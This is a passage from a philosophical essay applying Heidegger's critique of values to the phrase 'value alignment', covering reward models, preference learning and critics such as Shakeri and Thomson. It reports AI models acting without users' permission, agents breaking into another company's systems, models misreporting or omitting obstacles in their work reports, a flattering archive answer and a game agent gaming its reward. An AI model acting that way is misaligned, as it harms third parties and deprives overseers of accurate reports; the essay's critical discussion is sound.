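The defenders' best reply is that Heidegger rejected a *theory* of worth but kept worth itself. The evidence appears throughout *Letter on "Humanism"*. He says there that humanists have not yet realized "the proper dignity" of the human being, and a note in his copy of the 1949 edition explains this as the dignity that has come to be appropriate to human beings. He also speaks of what is fitting and, as Wearing notes, often of "measure." In 1935 he complained that values had come to provide the measure for everything in place of being. So he thinks there is a measure and that people are using the wrong one. Jean-Luc Nancy, a French philosopher who finds a real ethics in Heidegger, argues in *Originary Ethics* that we should take his thinking as our starting point, though he admits that it "wasn't equal to the dignity" it took as its theme.

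This refutes the charge that nothing matters for Heidegger, but it leaves open who has the dignity he speaks of. He locates it in guarding the truth of being. Wearing points out that this looks like a possibility a person may or may not fulfil, so it is unclear whether human beings have dignity simply by being human. This matters for the neighbour at the door, who needs the student to believe that she already has dignity.

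Heidegger also ranks things. He places Hölderlin above Goethe, calls the Marxist view of history superior to others, and describes the truth of being as "more essential than all values". If every act of valuing lets a thing count only through the valuer, then Hölderlin's greatness counts only through Heidegger. He plainly didn't believe that. He thought he saw a rank that was already there, and Hartmann thought we see values in the same way. So Heidegger readmits something he rejects, assessment by someone who tries to get it right, and this practice contradicts his claim that all valuing subjectivizes. But he doesn't readmit the picture of values as a set of items that people hold, and his objection to that picture is consistent with everything he says about dignity.

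Heidegger gives people no way to find out that they have misjudged what is fitting. A carpenter who wrongly judges that a joint fits will learn this when the chair wobbles, and someone who makes an unfitting remark can see it in a friend's face. "Fitting" works as a measure in these cases because something can show that the judgment was wrong. Heidegger asks people to find what fits the destiny of being, but he never says what would count as having misjudged it. In 1933 he badly misjudged what was fitting, and nothing in his later account of dwelling, assignment or letting be would have corrected him, though the people his government was dismissing and imprisoning could have.

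## What "value" and "alignment" mean in the phrase "value alignment"

Heidegger's objection is easiest to defend when it is aimed at people who treat what matters to them as entries on a scale. Whether it applies to "value alignment" depends on what people mean by the phrase. They have used "value" for at least four things: a number that a system maximizes, a preference that someone shows by choosing, a belief about what is good or right, and a disposition of the AI system. The researchers who introduced the phrase already mixed some of these meanings.

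### Where the phrase came from

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea back to Alan Turing, who said that a machine must have contact with people so that it may "adapt itself to their standards". But Turing said this in 1947 while explaining how a machine might become intelligent, and he went on to suggest that it play chess. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, came closer in 1960, though like Turing he did not speak of values. He wrote that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

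Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, did so in late 2014. He was replying to *The Myth Of AI* (2014), published on the website Edge, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called the fear of an AI takeover a re-creation of old religious ideas. Russell wrote that the danger comes from machines that are very good at making decisions, whether or not they are conscious. Such a machine picks the action with the highest expected utility, and its utility function gives each outcome a number. He warned that this function "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". FHI, a research institute at Oxford, reprinted the reply.

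Russell's reason was partly mathematical. A system that optimizes some variables will often push the others to extremes. Suppose engineers tell a system to maximize a factory's output at the lowest cost. That goal doesn't include the river beside the factory, so the system may heat the water until the fish die if doing so raises output even slightly. Russell therefore wanted researchers to aim for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He called this the value alignment problem and thought it was part of AI research, just as containment is part of nuclear fusion research.

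Around the same time, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, was looking for a new name for what it had called "Friendly AI". It also chose "aligned", but titled its research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, someone from MIRI recalls that earlier drafts referred to alignment with the "intentions of its programmers". They say the group left out "value" because learning what people value was only part of the problem, and because "value alignment" could sound as if people and AI systems both had values that had to be reconciled.

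*AI alignment*, a reference article from the same circle, compares the task to pointing a rocket in a particular direction. A rocket has no aims of its own, so in this comparison only people have values. According to the chronology in *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the shorter phrase "AI alignment" spread in 2018, when a newsletter and a research forum used it in their names.

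Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark departed from the rocket picture in their 2015 paper on research priorities, where they wrote of aligning "the values of powerful AI systems with our own values and preferences", the reading MIRI wanted to avoid. According to Kim and colleagues, they suggested two ways to do this. A system could infer people's preferences from their behavior, or researchers could copy the way human beings acquire ethical values. These are different projects, since a child who learns that lying is wrong has learned more than what her parents like.

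A year later Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel gave the phrase a mathematical definition, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. They describe a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. At the start only she knows what that is, so the robot has to work it out from what she does. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and she reaches for the coffee grinder. If she does this nine times in ten when she wants coffee and one time in ten when she wants tea, the robot should now be 90 per cent confident that she wants coffee. If it is still unsure, it can boil some water, which she will need either way. In a 2015 essay for Edge, Russell had used a similar example and stressed that the robot "is not learning to desire coffee or tea". It learns to help her get what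 she wants, and the definition applies even if she has no moral views.

Within about a year, researchers were using "value alignment" for respecting human dignity as well as for guessing whether someone wants coffee. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, AI researchers and others drew up 23 principles. The tenth, "Value Alignment", calls for designers to make sure that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems align with human values. The eleventh, "Human Values", mentions human dignity, which Heidegger objected to calling a value, along with rights, freedoms and cultural diversity.

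### A number to maximize

Russell tried to clear up the confusion between two senses of "value" in *Human Compatible* (2019). In ordinary usage, he writes, people use values to resolve moral dilemmas. In economics and AI, "value" means roughly the same as utility, which measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He says he means the technical sense, and recommends talking about preferences rather than values.

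Gardels, a magazine editor, quotes this passage in *Human-Compatible AI* because Russell had referred him to it. Gardels had objected that humanity has never agreed on one conception of the good life. Russell answered that nobody he knows in the field wants to put a single universal set of values into a machine, and that "putting in values" is the mistake he warns against. This is a fair reply for his own proposal, but he had also said in his 2015 essay that the work would turn moral philosophy into "a key industry sector", so critics had some reason to think he meant morality.

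"Value" has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) distinguishes the reward signal, a number the system receives as it acts, from the value function, which estimates how good a situation is in the long term. Suppose a robot in a maze gets a reward of 1 for stepping out of the exit, and each step of delay multiplies a future reward by 0.9. The square next to the exit then has a value of 1, the square before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The robot can follow these values out of the maze, but they don't measure whether leaving is good for anyone. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, one system learned to score points by driving in circles and crashing into obstacles, so driving in circles had a high value in the technical sense even though the system never finished the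 race.

Nobody can write down a reward for good conversation as easily as for leaving a maze, so developers of chatbots usually learn one from people's comparisons. They have a language model write two replies to the same request and ask someone which is better. With many such choices they train a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a single score, *r*. The standard formula, which goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns two scores into the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

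P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that about 82 people in 100 would choose A. When a rater chooses A, training moves the scores slightly further apart. When a rater chooses B, training pushes them together about four and a half times as hard, because the prediction was further off.

Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12.0 and 10.5, which still differ by 1.5, so the formula still gives 0.82. The scale has no natural zero, so a reply's score shows only how it compares with others, not whether it is good. When OpenAI researchers trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, they had to set a zero themselves, so they shifted the scores to make replies written by their contractors average zero.

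The gap between two scores reflects how reliably people choose one reply over the other, not how much the difference matters to them. Suppose that 99 raters in 100 prefer a reply with a missing comma restored to the same reply without it, and only 60 in 100 prefer an honest reply to a flattering one. To fit these choices, the reward model has to score the first pair about 4.6 points apart and the second pair about 0.4 apart. A system that maximizes the score therefore gains over ten times as much from restoring the comma as from being honest.

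A single scale also forces people's comparisons into one order. Raters might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is kinder, and C to A because it is shorter. No three scores can represent all these preferences, and if the majorities are equally large, the formula fits best when all three replies have the same score. The raters would then appear to have seen no difference, even though they had a good reason for each preference.

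### A preference shown in choices

The scores come from choices, which brings in a second meaning of "value": what a person prefers, as her behaviour reveals it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, thinks that "value" often serves as a place-holder, and he lists six things that an AI system could follow instead of leaving the word vague:

1. what someone instructs it to do
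2. what she intends it to do
3. what her behaviour shows she prefers
4. what she would want if she were rational and informed
5. what is in her interest
6. what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this

A person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values can easily conflict, so an assistant could respect any one of them and go against another. Suppose a man who has smoked for thirty years tells his assistant to order the usual. He intends it to buy cigarettes, and his behaviour shows that he prefers them. If he were thinking clearly he might want to stop, and stopping would certainly be in his interest. He may also believe that nobody has any business interfering with what he smokes.

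Gabriel objects to relying on the preferences that behaviour reveals. People want things that harm them, and they have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Those who have had little all their lives may stop wanting more, as the economist Amartya Sen pointed out. Inferring preferences is also technically difficult, because many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour. A woman who always takes the stairs may want the exercise, fear the lift or be too impatient to wait for it.

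Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, adds that people often say one thing and do another. She refers to work that began with the sociologist Richard LaPiere. In the early 1930s he travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of some 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to these places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, over 90 per cent of those who answered said no. A system that learned from the owners' conduct would conclude that they valued hospitality, and a system that learned from their letters would conclude the opposite. (The person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the desk, which makes it still harder to say whose values either system had learned.)

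Li also doubts that adding up individual preferences gives the values of a group. Nurses may be trained to focus on the whole patient and to speak up for her, while doctors concentrate more on accurate diagnosis and treatment. Pooling their preferences could hide both this difference and the principles the two professions share, such as respect for a patient's autonomy.

The most systematic evidence that researchers treat the two ideas as one comes from Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started with four much-cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that deal centrally with value alignment. Two team members read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. Of the 94 papers, 79 per cent never define or describe values, 82 per cent use preferences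 as a substitute for them, and 91 per cent do not identify whose values they mean.

These figures are rougher than they look. The readers agreed about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defines values, but their Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.22, where 1 would be perfect. They agreed more often on whether a paper treats values as preferences (85.5 per cent, with a kappa of 0.47). The choice of papers also biases the result towards preferences, since people who cite work on learning from human preferences will probably use preferences themselves. So the study shows what one influential line of research assumes, not what everyone means by "value alignment".

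The InstructGPT team wrote that their method aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than with any broader notion of human values.

### A belief about what is good

Kim and colleagues complained in 2018 that researchers attended to "the 'A' part and not the 'V' part" of value alignment. They mainly worried that engineers would infer what people ought to do from what people do. An engineer could build a machine that is always honest, or one that is only as honest as the average person. Kim and colleagues call the second approach "mimetic". They mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, which learned from users' racist and misogynistic messages and began to send similar ones. They also describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching considerate pedestrians, and suggest that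 it might have learned to jostle people on a crowded street in New York.

They propose to "anchor" systems in values that do not depend on other values, such as honesty, fairness and health. This rules out a machine that is only as honest as the average person, but someone still has to choose the anchors and say what they require. Many researchers have since worked on "value", the neglected half of the phrase, and some try to accommodate people with different values. Smart and colleagues think that even this newer work remains within the economists' framework of preferences and utility.

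Gabriel uses the moral sense when he discusses values themselves, which he says are, roughly, facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. He points out that nobody can align a system with such facts directly, so in practice developers would have to align it with "some set of beliefs about value, not with value itself".

For this reason he thinks the existence of objective values matters less than one might expect. If they exist and people's beliefs reliably track them, a system that follows those beliefs will also follow the values. If they don't exist, it may still be wise to follow a community's moral beliefs, because they rule out many malicious goals and help people cooperate. Moral beliefs also cover things that a record of someone's preferences or interests can miss, such as other people's rights, animal welfare and the claims of future generations.

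Gabriel is right that developers have only beliefs to work with, but this doesn't settle what they want a system to match. An astronomer's software also contains only beliefs about the mass of the moon, and the astronomer still wants it to be right about the moon. Likewise, developers who give a system people's beliefs about cruelty may want it to be right about cruelty. The comparison is limited because the astronomer can measure the moon again in another way, while someone who doubts a moral belief has to rely on further moral judgments. Those judgments can still correct the belief, for example when people affected by it explain what it has done to them.

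Kim and colleagues cite a case that shows why the distinction matters. Delegates to Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1837–38 voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. A system that followed the majority's beliefs would have been perfectly aligned with those beliefs. Anyone who thinks something would still have been wrong with that system is judging it by more than what the majority believed.

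Gabriel would agree that the majority was wrong, because he says that nobody can work out what people ought to do just by studying what they already believe. He thinks developers should look for a fair way of choosing principles that people with different reasonable beliefs about value could endorse on reflection, rather than for the true moral theory. So by aligning AI with human values, he means aligning it with principles that people could accept together, which may differ from what they currently prefer or believe.

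### A disposition of the model

People who say that a chatbot has good values are usually describing how it tends to act. Gabriel and Ghazavi say that compassion in an AI system would be a standing disposition, which depends on what the system would do in many different circumstances, so a single kind reply is not enough. They think it makes little sense to ask whether simpler technologies are compassionate. One can ask whether a car's designers cared about its passengers, but not whether the car does.

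AI companies now describe their own models in these terms. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic sets out the values it hopes its Claude models will have. By "good values" it means genuine care and ethical motivation, with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a fixed set of correct answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, focuses more on how a model should behave and whose instructions should take priority. Both documents state the companies' intentions and are not evidence of how the models act.

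The disposition is also different from the reward. Training with a reward model changes how a chatbot tends to reply, but the finished chatbot normally runs without using a score. Its developers may know that raters liked its replies but not what it would do in a situation no rater saw. Similarly, a teacher may know a pupil's marks but not whether he would cheat if left unsupervised.

Researchers disagree about whether models have stable values in this sense. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that large language models have "structurally coherent, broad value systems", and that more capable models behave more as if they were maximizing a utility function. Smart and colleagues ask why this should surprise anyone, given that developers train the models according to the axioms of rational choice. Li reports two studies that point the other way. In one, surveys of a model's cultural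 values gave unstable results that depended on how the survey was set up. In the other, models showed a coherent structure of values only when prompted to take on a personality. Part of the disagreement may come from the tests, since a model could choose consistently between outcomes but answer questionnaires inconsistently. All these researchers tested models that companies have since replaced.

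In this fourth sense, people and AI systems both have values, and alignment means bringing the system's values into line with people's. Someone who pictures a rocket will therefore misunderstand a company that talks about its model's character.

### Whether the vagueness does any harm

Smart and colleagues complain that the phrase "value alignment" has no agreed meaning. They cite a paper by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues that called "alignment" an "empty signifier", a word that stands in for whatever people aspire to. A vague name for a field is not a serious fault in itself. Doctors have never agreed on an exact definition of health, but they can still treat patients.

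The ambiguity of "value-aligned" does more harm when a company uses the term to describe a product. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives because the company said its training method made them value-aligned. They also report that nobody had independently evaluated the method. Suppose a historian asks such a system whether the archive supports her theory. It might say yes even though the documents are ambiguous. Raters may well have preferred confident and agreeable answers, so this reply could score highly, and it would give her what she hoped for. It would also be dishonest, and the Parliament presumably wants an honest archive. The officials who bought the system could not have known from the term "value-aligned" which kind of answer to expect.

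## Heidegger's argument applied to the phrase, step by step

Suppose a care home is considering buying a system that will decide how two night nurses divide their time among forty residents. The manager wants it to respect the residents' dignity, and the seller assures her that it is aligned with human values. Heidegger's texts suggest four complaints about that assurance. It implies that the system is neutral until someone adds values. It turns what people care about into contents that engineers can specify and match. It treats values as a means of keeping people safe and in charge, and it makes human beings the measure of everything. These applications to AI are inferences from his texts, except where a later author makes them.

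Someone who accepts all four could still draw weaker or stronger conclusions. Perhaps only the word misleads, and researchers could do the same work under a better name. Perhaps the framing also leads people to overlook options, because a manager who asks which values the system should have may never ask whether a system should divide the nurses' time at all. Or perhaps the whole project is nihilistic, and aligning machines with values helps to bring about a world in which things count only as conditions for somebody's will, whatever people call the project. The seller could meet the first conclusion by rewriting her brochure, but the third would be an objection to selling the system at all.

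### A neutral system with values added

The phrase "value alignment" suggests that engineers build something capable and then bring it into line with values. According to Smart and colleagues, developers of language models work in roughly this order. They train a model to predict how a text continues, which does not make it safe or useful for any particular purpose, and then steer it towards replies that people judge to be good.

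In *Being and Time*, Heidegger attacked a similar order of explanation, in which the theorist starts with a bare hammer and then adds its usefulness. Applied to the care home, his argument would be that the system was never neutral. It exists because someone already saw the night shift as a stock of minutes to distribute, and the manager asked for dignity only afterward.

Shakeri, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, makes the point more exact with a calculation in *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a Heideggerian reading of machine learning. Many models learn by minimizing the square of their errors. Suppose half the residents like to wake at six and half at ten, and the system must predict a time for a resident it knows nothing else about. If it predicts six, the squared error is 0 for half of them and 16 for the rest, an average of 8. If it predicts eight, the squared error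 is 4 for everyone. The system therefore learns to predict eight, a time when nobody wants to wake. Shakeri stresses that this is not a malfunction, because the rule for counting errors already treats different ways of living as deviations from an average. He grants that engineers have methods that keep the two groups apart, but whoever picks the method has already decided something about what matters before anyone mentions values.

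Few engineers would deny this, and they can talk about a system's values without imagining a layer on top of a bare thing. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) notes that even people who reject the idea of neutral technology don't think values are literally attached to a hammer or a car. They think a design can by itself give good reasons to expect effects that agree with some value, and the paper argues that a computational model can be value-laden in this way. Engineers can also rightly describe manufacture as a series of steps. A toolmaker forges a blade before she sharpens it, but that doesn't make sharpness foreign to blades. A language model is even harder to regard as a neutral object, since it has learned from human writing full of praise, reproach and apology before any rater compares its replies.

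So the complaint is right about a picture that the phrase encourages, and it supports the conclusion that the word misleads. The manager is likely to raise the question of dignity last, after the choice of what to predict has already affected it. The complaint doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because engineers who see the problem can raise the question earlier and still call their work value alignment.

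### Contents to specify and match

To align two things, someone has to be able to compare them. What people care about must therefore take a form that can be compared with the system's behaviour. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) argues that an aligned system must be aligned with something, that this must be moral values, and that these must ultimately rest on foundational values, of which it proposes five. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) sets three conditions for values that could serve as a target: people must be able to understand them, they must be clear enough to judge a model's behaviour by, and there must be a way to combine or reconcile them if many people are to shape the model. These requirements are sensible, but they also determine in advance what kind of thing can count as mattering.

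The care home's seller can't use "dignity" as it stands, so she asks the manager what it consists of. The manager suggests two rules that can be checked: staff should knock before they enter, and no one who rings should wait more than ten minutes. But the list doesn't cover one resident, a retired headmistress who can't bear to hear a stranger use her first name at three in the morning. The manager can add a rule for her, but other residents have similar sensitivities, and the nurses learn most of them by spending time with the residents.

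Heidegger wrote in 1938 that people turn their needs into goals and finally treat values as objects in themselves. Some of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed come close to that last stage. They replace human raters with language models, on the grounds that the raters are too slow, too expensive, or unreliable about their own preferences. Smart and colleagues call this "alignment without humans". One paper claims that models can "achieve value alignment by themselves". If values are contents that a system has to match, it makes sense to get them from the cheapest source.

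A defender of specification can say that exact wording often protects people. "Nobody may tie a resident to her bed without a doctor's order" is a very specific rule, and it protects her even when the nurse is tired or dislikes her. Lawyers do not degrade torture victims by drafting a ban on torture. Contents also need not be one-word abstractions. *What are human values* takes its first definition of a value from the philosopher Charles Taylor and treats values as criteria that people use when they choose. A nurse sitting with a frightened man might use the criterion of whether he wants an explanation or just company. She has to look at him to apply it, which is close to what Heidegger called favouring, though this comparison is an inference and does not come from the paper.

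Stating what matters is therefore harmless in itself. The harm comes when the statement replaces what it was about and nobody is left who could notice the difference. That possibility supports the conclusion that the word "value" misleads. It is also the best support any of the four complaints offers for the conclusion that the framing hides options. If part of a resident's dignity depends on someone's attention to her, the manager could leave the nurses to divide their own time, but that option will not appear on any list of values for the system to have.

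An alignment researcher may answer that this isn't her job, just as a mechanic who aligns the wheels doesn't decide whether the owner should drive. That answer would be enough if the owner never took the mechanic's certificate as advice about the journey. But the manager may well take "aligned with human values" as advice about whether to hand over the decision, because that is how it sounds. Researchers have raised related doubts that don't depend on Heidegger. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) questions whether value alignment is the right framework, given how unsettled it is whether values exist, whether they are universal and how they bear on what one should do. It calls for alternative or complementary framings and lists the risk of imposing values among its open problems.

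### Whether "values" is only shorthand

An engineer might find this beside the point, because she says "values" as an astronomer says "sunrise", without any theory attached. Kim and colleagues complained in 2018 that her field neglected the topic, but that neglect would even count in her favour, since people who ignore a question have presumably not adopted a bad answer to it. Some researchers whom Smart and colleagues quote explicitly disclaim a theory. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their approach was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that people could supply enough feedback. Burns and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was "no need to solve human values" to align a model well enough to avoid catastrophe.

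Heidegger never answered this objection, but his likely answer follows from his view that people's handling of things carries an understanding of them, whether or not they profess one. He also called language "the house of being" in the *Letter on "Humanism"*. The comparison with the astronomer supports him, because she leaves "sunrise" out of her equations, while the engineer computes with what she calls values. Leike's proviso already commits him to the view that whatever people care about can reach a machine as feedback.

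Smart and colleagues make a similar argument without Heidegger. They hold that anyone who aligns models by optimizing preferences commits, at a minimum, to believing that values are individual, rational, static, abstract, and expressible on one scale to be maximized. In their sample, 90 per cent of the papers treat values as measurable and 87 per cent use utility maximization. The evidence is uneven, because two readers of the same paper agreed 89 per cent of the time on measurability but only 51 per cent on whether it treated values as static, which is not much better than guessing.

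The argument also moves too quickly from method to belief. A surveyor can treat a field as flat without believing that the earth is flat. To find out what she believes, one would have to see what she does when the method doesn't fit the world. When raters' preferences run in a circle, so that no set of scores can represent them, an engineer who uses "values" as shorthand will say that the scores leave something out. If she says instead that the raters were inconsistent, she has accepted the theory behind the method. This test is an inference, not something Heidegger proposed, and different engineers would presumably get different results.

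The shorthand objection therefore refutes the charge that engineers as a group hold a false theory of value. It doesn't defend the phrase itself, because people outside the laboratory have only the words to go by. The care home's manager will take "values" in its ordinary sense, whatever an engineer privately meant by it.

### Shakeri's case for dropping alignment

The most direct connection between Heidegger's philosophy and the alignment problem is in a single paragraph of Shakeri's paper. The paper as a whole draws parallels between machine learning and Heidegger's ideas, and Shakeri says that they are only parallels. His main term is *Ge-stell*, or "enframing", Heidegger's name for the essence of modern technology. It is a way of revealing in which things show up as stock, ready for people to order and optimize.

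Shakeri thinks that engineers' improvements refine this outlook without leaving it. His example is fairness, which researchers often write as an optimization problem:

minimize L(θ) subject to d(G₁, G₂) ≤ ε

Here L counts the model's errors, θ stands for its adjustable settings, d measures the disparity between two groups of people, and ε is the largest disparity the designer will accept. Suppose a bank lets approval rates for two groups differ by five percentage points, and finds that allowing six would make 0.3 per cent more of its lending decisions correct. The bank then knows how much accuracy it gives up for that point of fairness. Shakeri doesn't call this wrong, but he thinks justice may demand a respect for persons that can't be traded off at any rate. He points to researchers who have turned instead to people's right to contest a decision, to fair procedures, or to designing systems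 together with those they affect.

Shakeri then argues that a machine can't recognize when optimizing is the wrong thing to do. Heidegger used "care" (*Sorge*) for the basic structure of human existence, in which a person's own life is always at issue for her. A model doesn't face death and has nothing at stake, so on Shakeri's account it has no standpoint from which to question its objective. A triage algorithm that cuts costs by turning away expensive patients has done what it was designed to do. People and institutions can also pursue an objective without questioning it, but a manager who schedules her staff by algorithm may feel that something is badly wrong even though the schedule is optimal.

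In the passage on alignment, Shakeri calls the alignment problem a "pseudo-problem" that disappears once people treat AI as equipment rather than as an emerging mind. Nobody has to make a calculator care about human values. Values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them, and encoding them as targets misunderstands them by turning them into resources to maximize. Shakeri argues that engineers should instead calibrate the instrument to serve the particular person responsible for using it. That person supplies the purpose and bears the risk, while the machine does the computation. When a chatbot makes something up, it is out of calibration rather than lying, and engineers can work on that. Decisions with irreversible consequences always need a human being, because only a human can suffer from having got them wrong.

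Parts of this argument are weaker than they look. Having an exchange rate between two things doesn't commit anyone to trading them. A town that bans heavy lorries from an old bridge can work out how much extra fuel the ban uses and still refuse to trade the bridge for the savings. "Target" and "resource" are also different notions, since a resource serves something else, while a target is what the other steps serve. Heidegger did connect them, through Nietzsche's idea that every value is a condition the will sets for itself, but Shakeri doesn't argue for that idea. Shakeri also keeps the word "value". He closes by asking whether people will remember "what value actually is", a question that the Heidegger of the *Letter on "Humanism"* would have treated as part of the problem.

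The claim that alignment is a pseudo-problem can be set against events of 2026. In September OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking users for permission and at times failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* describes an earlier case in which hundreds of the company's internal agents broke into another company's systems while working on a test.

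Shakeri could call all of these calibration errors, and the cases support him in one respect, since a user can object to a system that exceeds its instructions without first teaching it to care about justice. But people calibrate a thermometer against a temperature they already know, and they have no such reference for a system that acts on a person's behalf. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness". Suppose someone asks a system to tidy a folder that she shares with colleagues. If it checks with her about every file, it is useless. If it deletes a colleague's draft, it has gone too far. How much it should do without asking depends on what she and her colleagues would mind, and finding that out is a large part of what people have meant by alignment, including the versions that mention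 only a user's intentions.

Misreporting is a worse problem for Shakeri, because his remedy relies on the person in charge, who can take responsibility for a decision only if the instrument accurately reports what it did. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after briefly pausing training of its most capable systems and resuming once it had cut off their internet access. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own safety documentation, the new models more often leave out obstacles they met when they report on their work, and that the company is investigating why. A night nurse who approved a rota based on such a report would be responsible for it without knowing what the model had left out.

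Dropping the word "alignment" therefore does not solve the problem, so on this point Shakeri shows at most that the word misleads. His better contribution is a proposal to teach data science students a unit called "When Not to Optimize". Students would study cases such as health care reduced to cost, or a person's worth encoded as a risk score, and discuss what was wrong even where the technique worked. Asking that question does not require believing that a machine must be mortal to care. It also brings back the option of not optimizing a decision at all, which the phrase "value alignment" tends to hide.

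### Values as a means to survival and control

Researchers often explain why alignment matters by describing what could happen without it. Gabriel and Ghazavi define the challenge as ensuring that AI systems are properly aligned with human values and stay amenable to human control. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* calls for a solution that both protects humanity's survival and brings about a good future. These two goals resemble the preservation and enhancement in Nietzsche's definition of value. If a laboratory wants honest systems only because dishonest ones might escape its control, a Heideggerian could infer that it values honesty only as a means of keeping control.

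Some people probably do reason like this, but most of them would say they'd still want honesty if control were guaranteed. A historian doesn't want an archive's assistant to mislead her even if it poses no danger to anyone. The wish to survive also isn't a will to power. Family members who leave a flooding house together don't thereby treat each other as means of staying alive, and they may want to stay alive largely for each other's sake. Gabriel and Ghazavi name both control and values, and don't derive either from the other.

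In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), Iain Thomson, a philosopher at the University of New Mexico, raises a subtler worry about control. He begins with people's fears. In March 2023, nearly 35,000 people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. Thomson finds the steps from present systems to global catastrophe hazy. He says there is no evidence of AI systems inventing ends of their own, and asks what could move something that cares about nothing to do so. He thinks it more plausible that they will find surprising means to the ends people give them.

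The cases of 2026 fit that distinction, since the systems overstepped while doing tasks that people had set. But the distinction is less reassuring than it may have seemed when he wrote, because the agents broke into a company's systems, and the fact that people had set the goal made this no better for the company.

Thomson's main argument is that the fear leads people to seek more control. Heidegger told his students in 1951 that humanity had perhaps for centuries "acted too much and thought too little". On Thomson's reading, the alarming state of technology and the urgent demand to control it both come from understanding everything as resources to optimize. More control doesn't change that understanding, so new alarms follow. He thinks people should still fix the problems they can, but he wants to free them from the belief that control is the only meaningful response. He also rejects the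 opposite hope that a superintelligence will solve humanity's problems, and he sees a displaced religious longing in OpenAI's mission.

Thomson's account of recurring alarms may be true, but OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 and the omissions in GPT-6.2's reports two months later don't confirm it. A simpler explanation would work as well, which is that companies compete to sell systems that finish long tasks without help, and such systems have many chances to overstep or gloss over difficulties.

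Thomson's book brings out a weakness in Shakeri's proposal, although Thomson doesn't discuss it and the comparison is an inference. If the person supplies the purpose and the machine is her transparent tool, she is once more a subject who sets ends, and everything else is a means. Shakeri has used Heidegger's philosophy to restore a picture that Heidegger spent much of his life questioning.

Of the four complaints, the one about survival and control would most directly support the conclusion that the project is nihilistic if every wish for safety were will to power, but Heidegger never showed that it is. The complaint also gives little support to the idea that the framing hides options, since many people signed the 2023 letter because they feared for human survival, and they asked laboratories to stop.

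### The human being as the measure

Heidegger charges that all valuing lets a thing count only through the valuer. This appears to fit the phrase "value alignment" exactly. If a system follows *human* values, a forest or a whale would seem to count only as far as people care about it.

Some recent critics of value alignment say something close to this. Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, criticize it for being human-centred, treating technology as a mere instrument and relying on control. They think these faults let values pass the wrong way, from machines to people, in three stages: AI systems deceive people about values, people hand over their authority, and the systems' values then colonize theirs. They propose instead a balanced structure with two subjects, humanity and AI. Xia, in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, wants to replace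 value alignment with "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition.

Heidegger would probably not have welcomed either remedy. His complaint that internationalism only enlarges nationalism suggests why, though applying it here is an inference. Adding a second subject beside the human one gives the world two centres, but the forest still matters only because it matters to some subject. Mutual recognition also has a practical difficulty, since it needs a partner capable of recognition, and whether any AI system is capable of it is at least as uncertain as what human values are.

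The better reply to the charge is that "human" identifies who holds the values and leaves open what they are about. Human astronomy, for example, is mostly not about human beings. People who campaign for whales usually do so for the whales' sake, and if valuing can be a way of recognizing worth, they may be recognizing a worth that whales would have even without people to value them. Gabriel allows for this when he says that concern for animals is better based on the idea that they too have value than on how much people happen to care about them.

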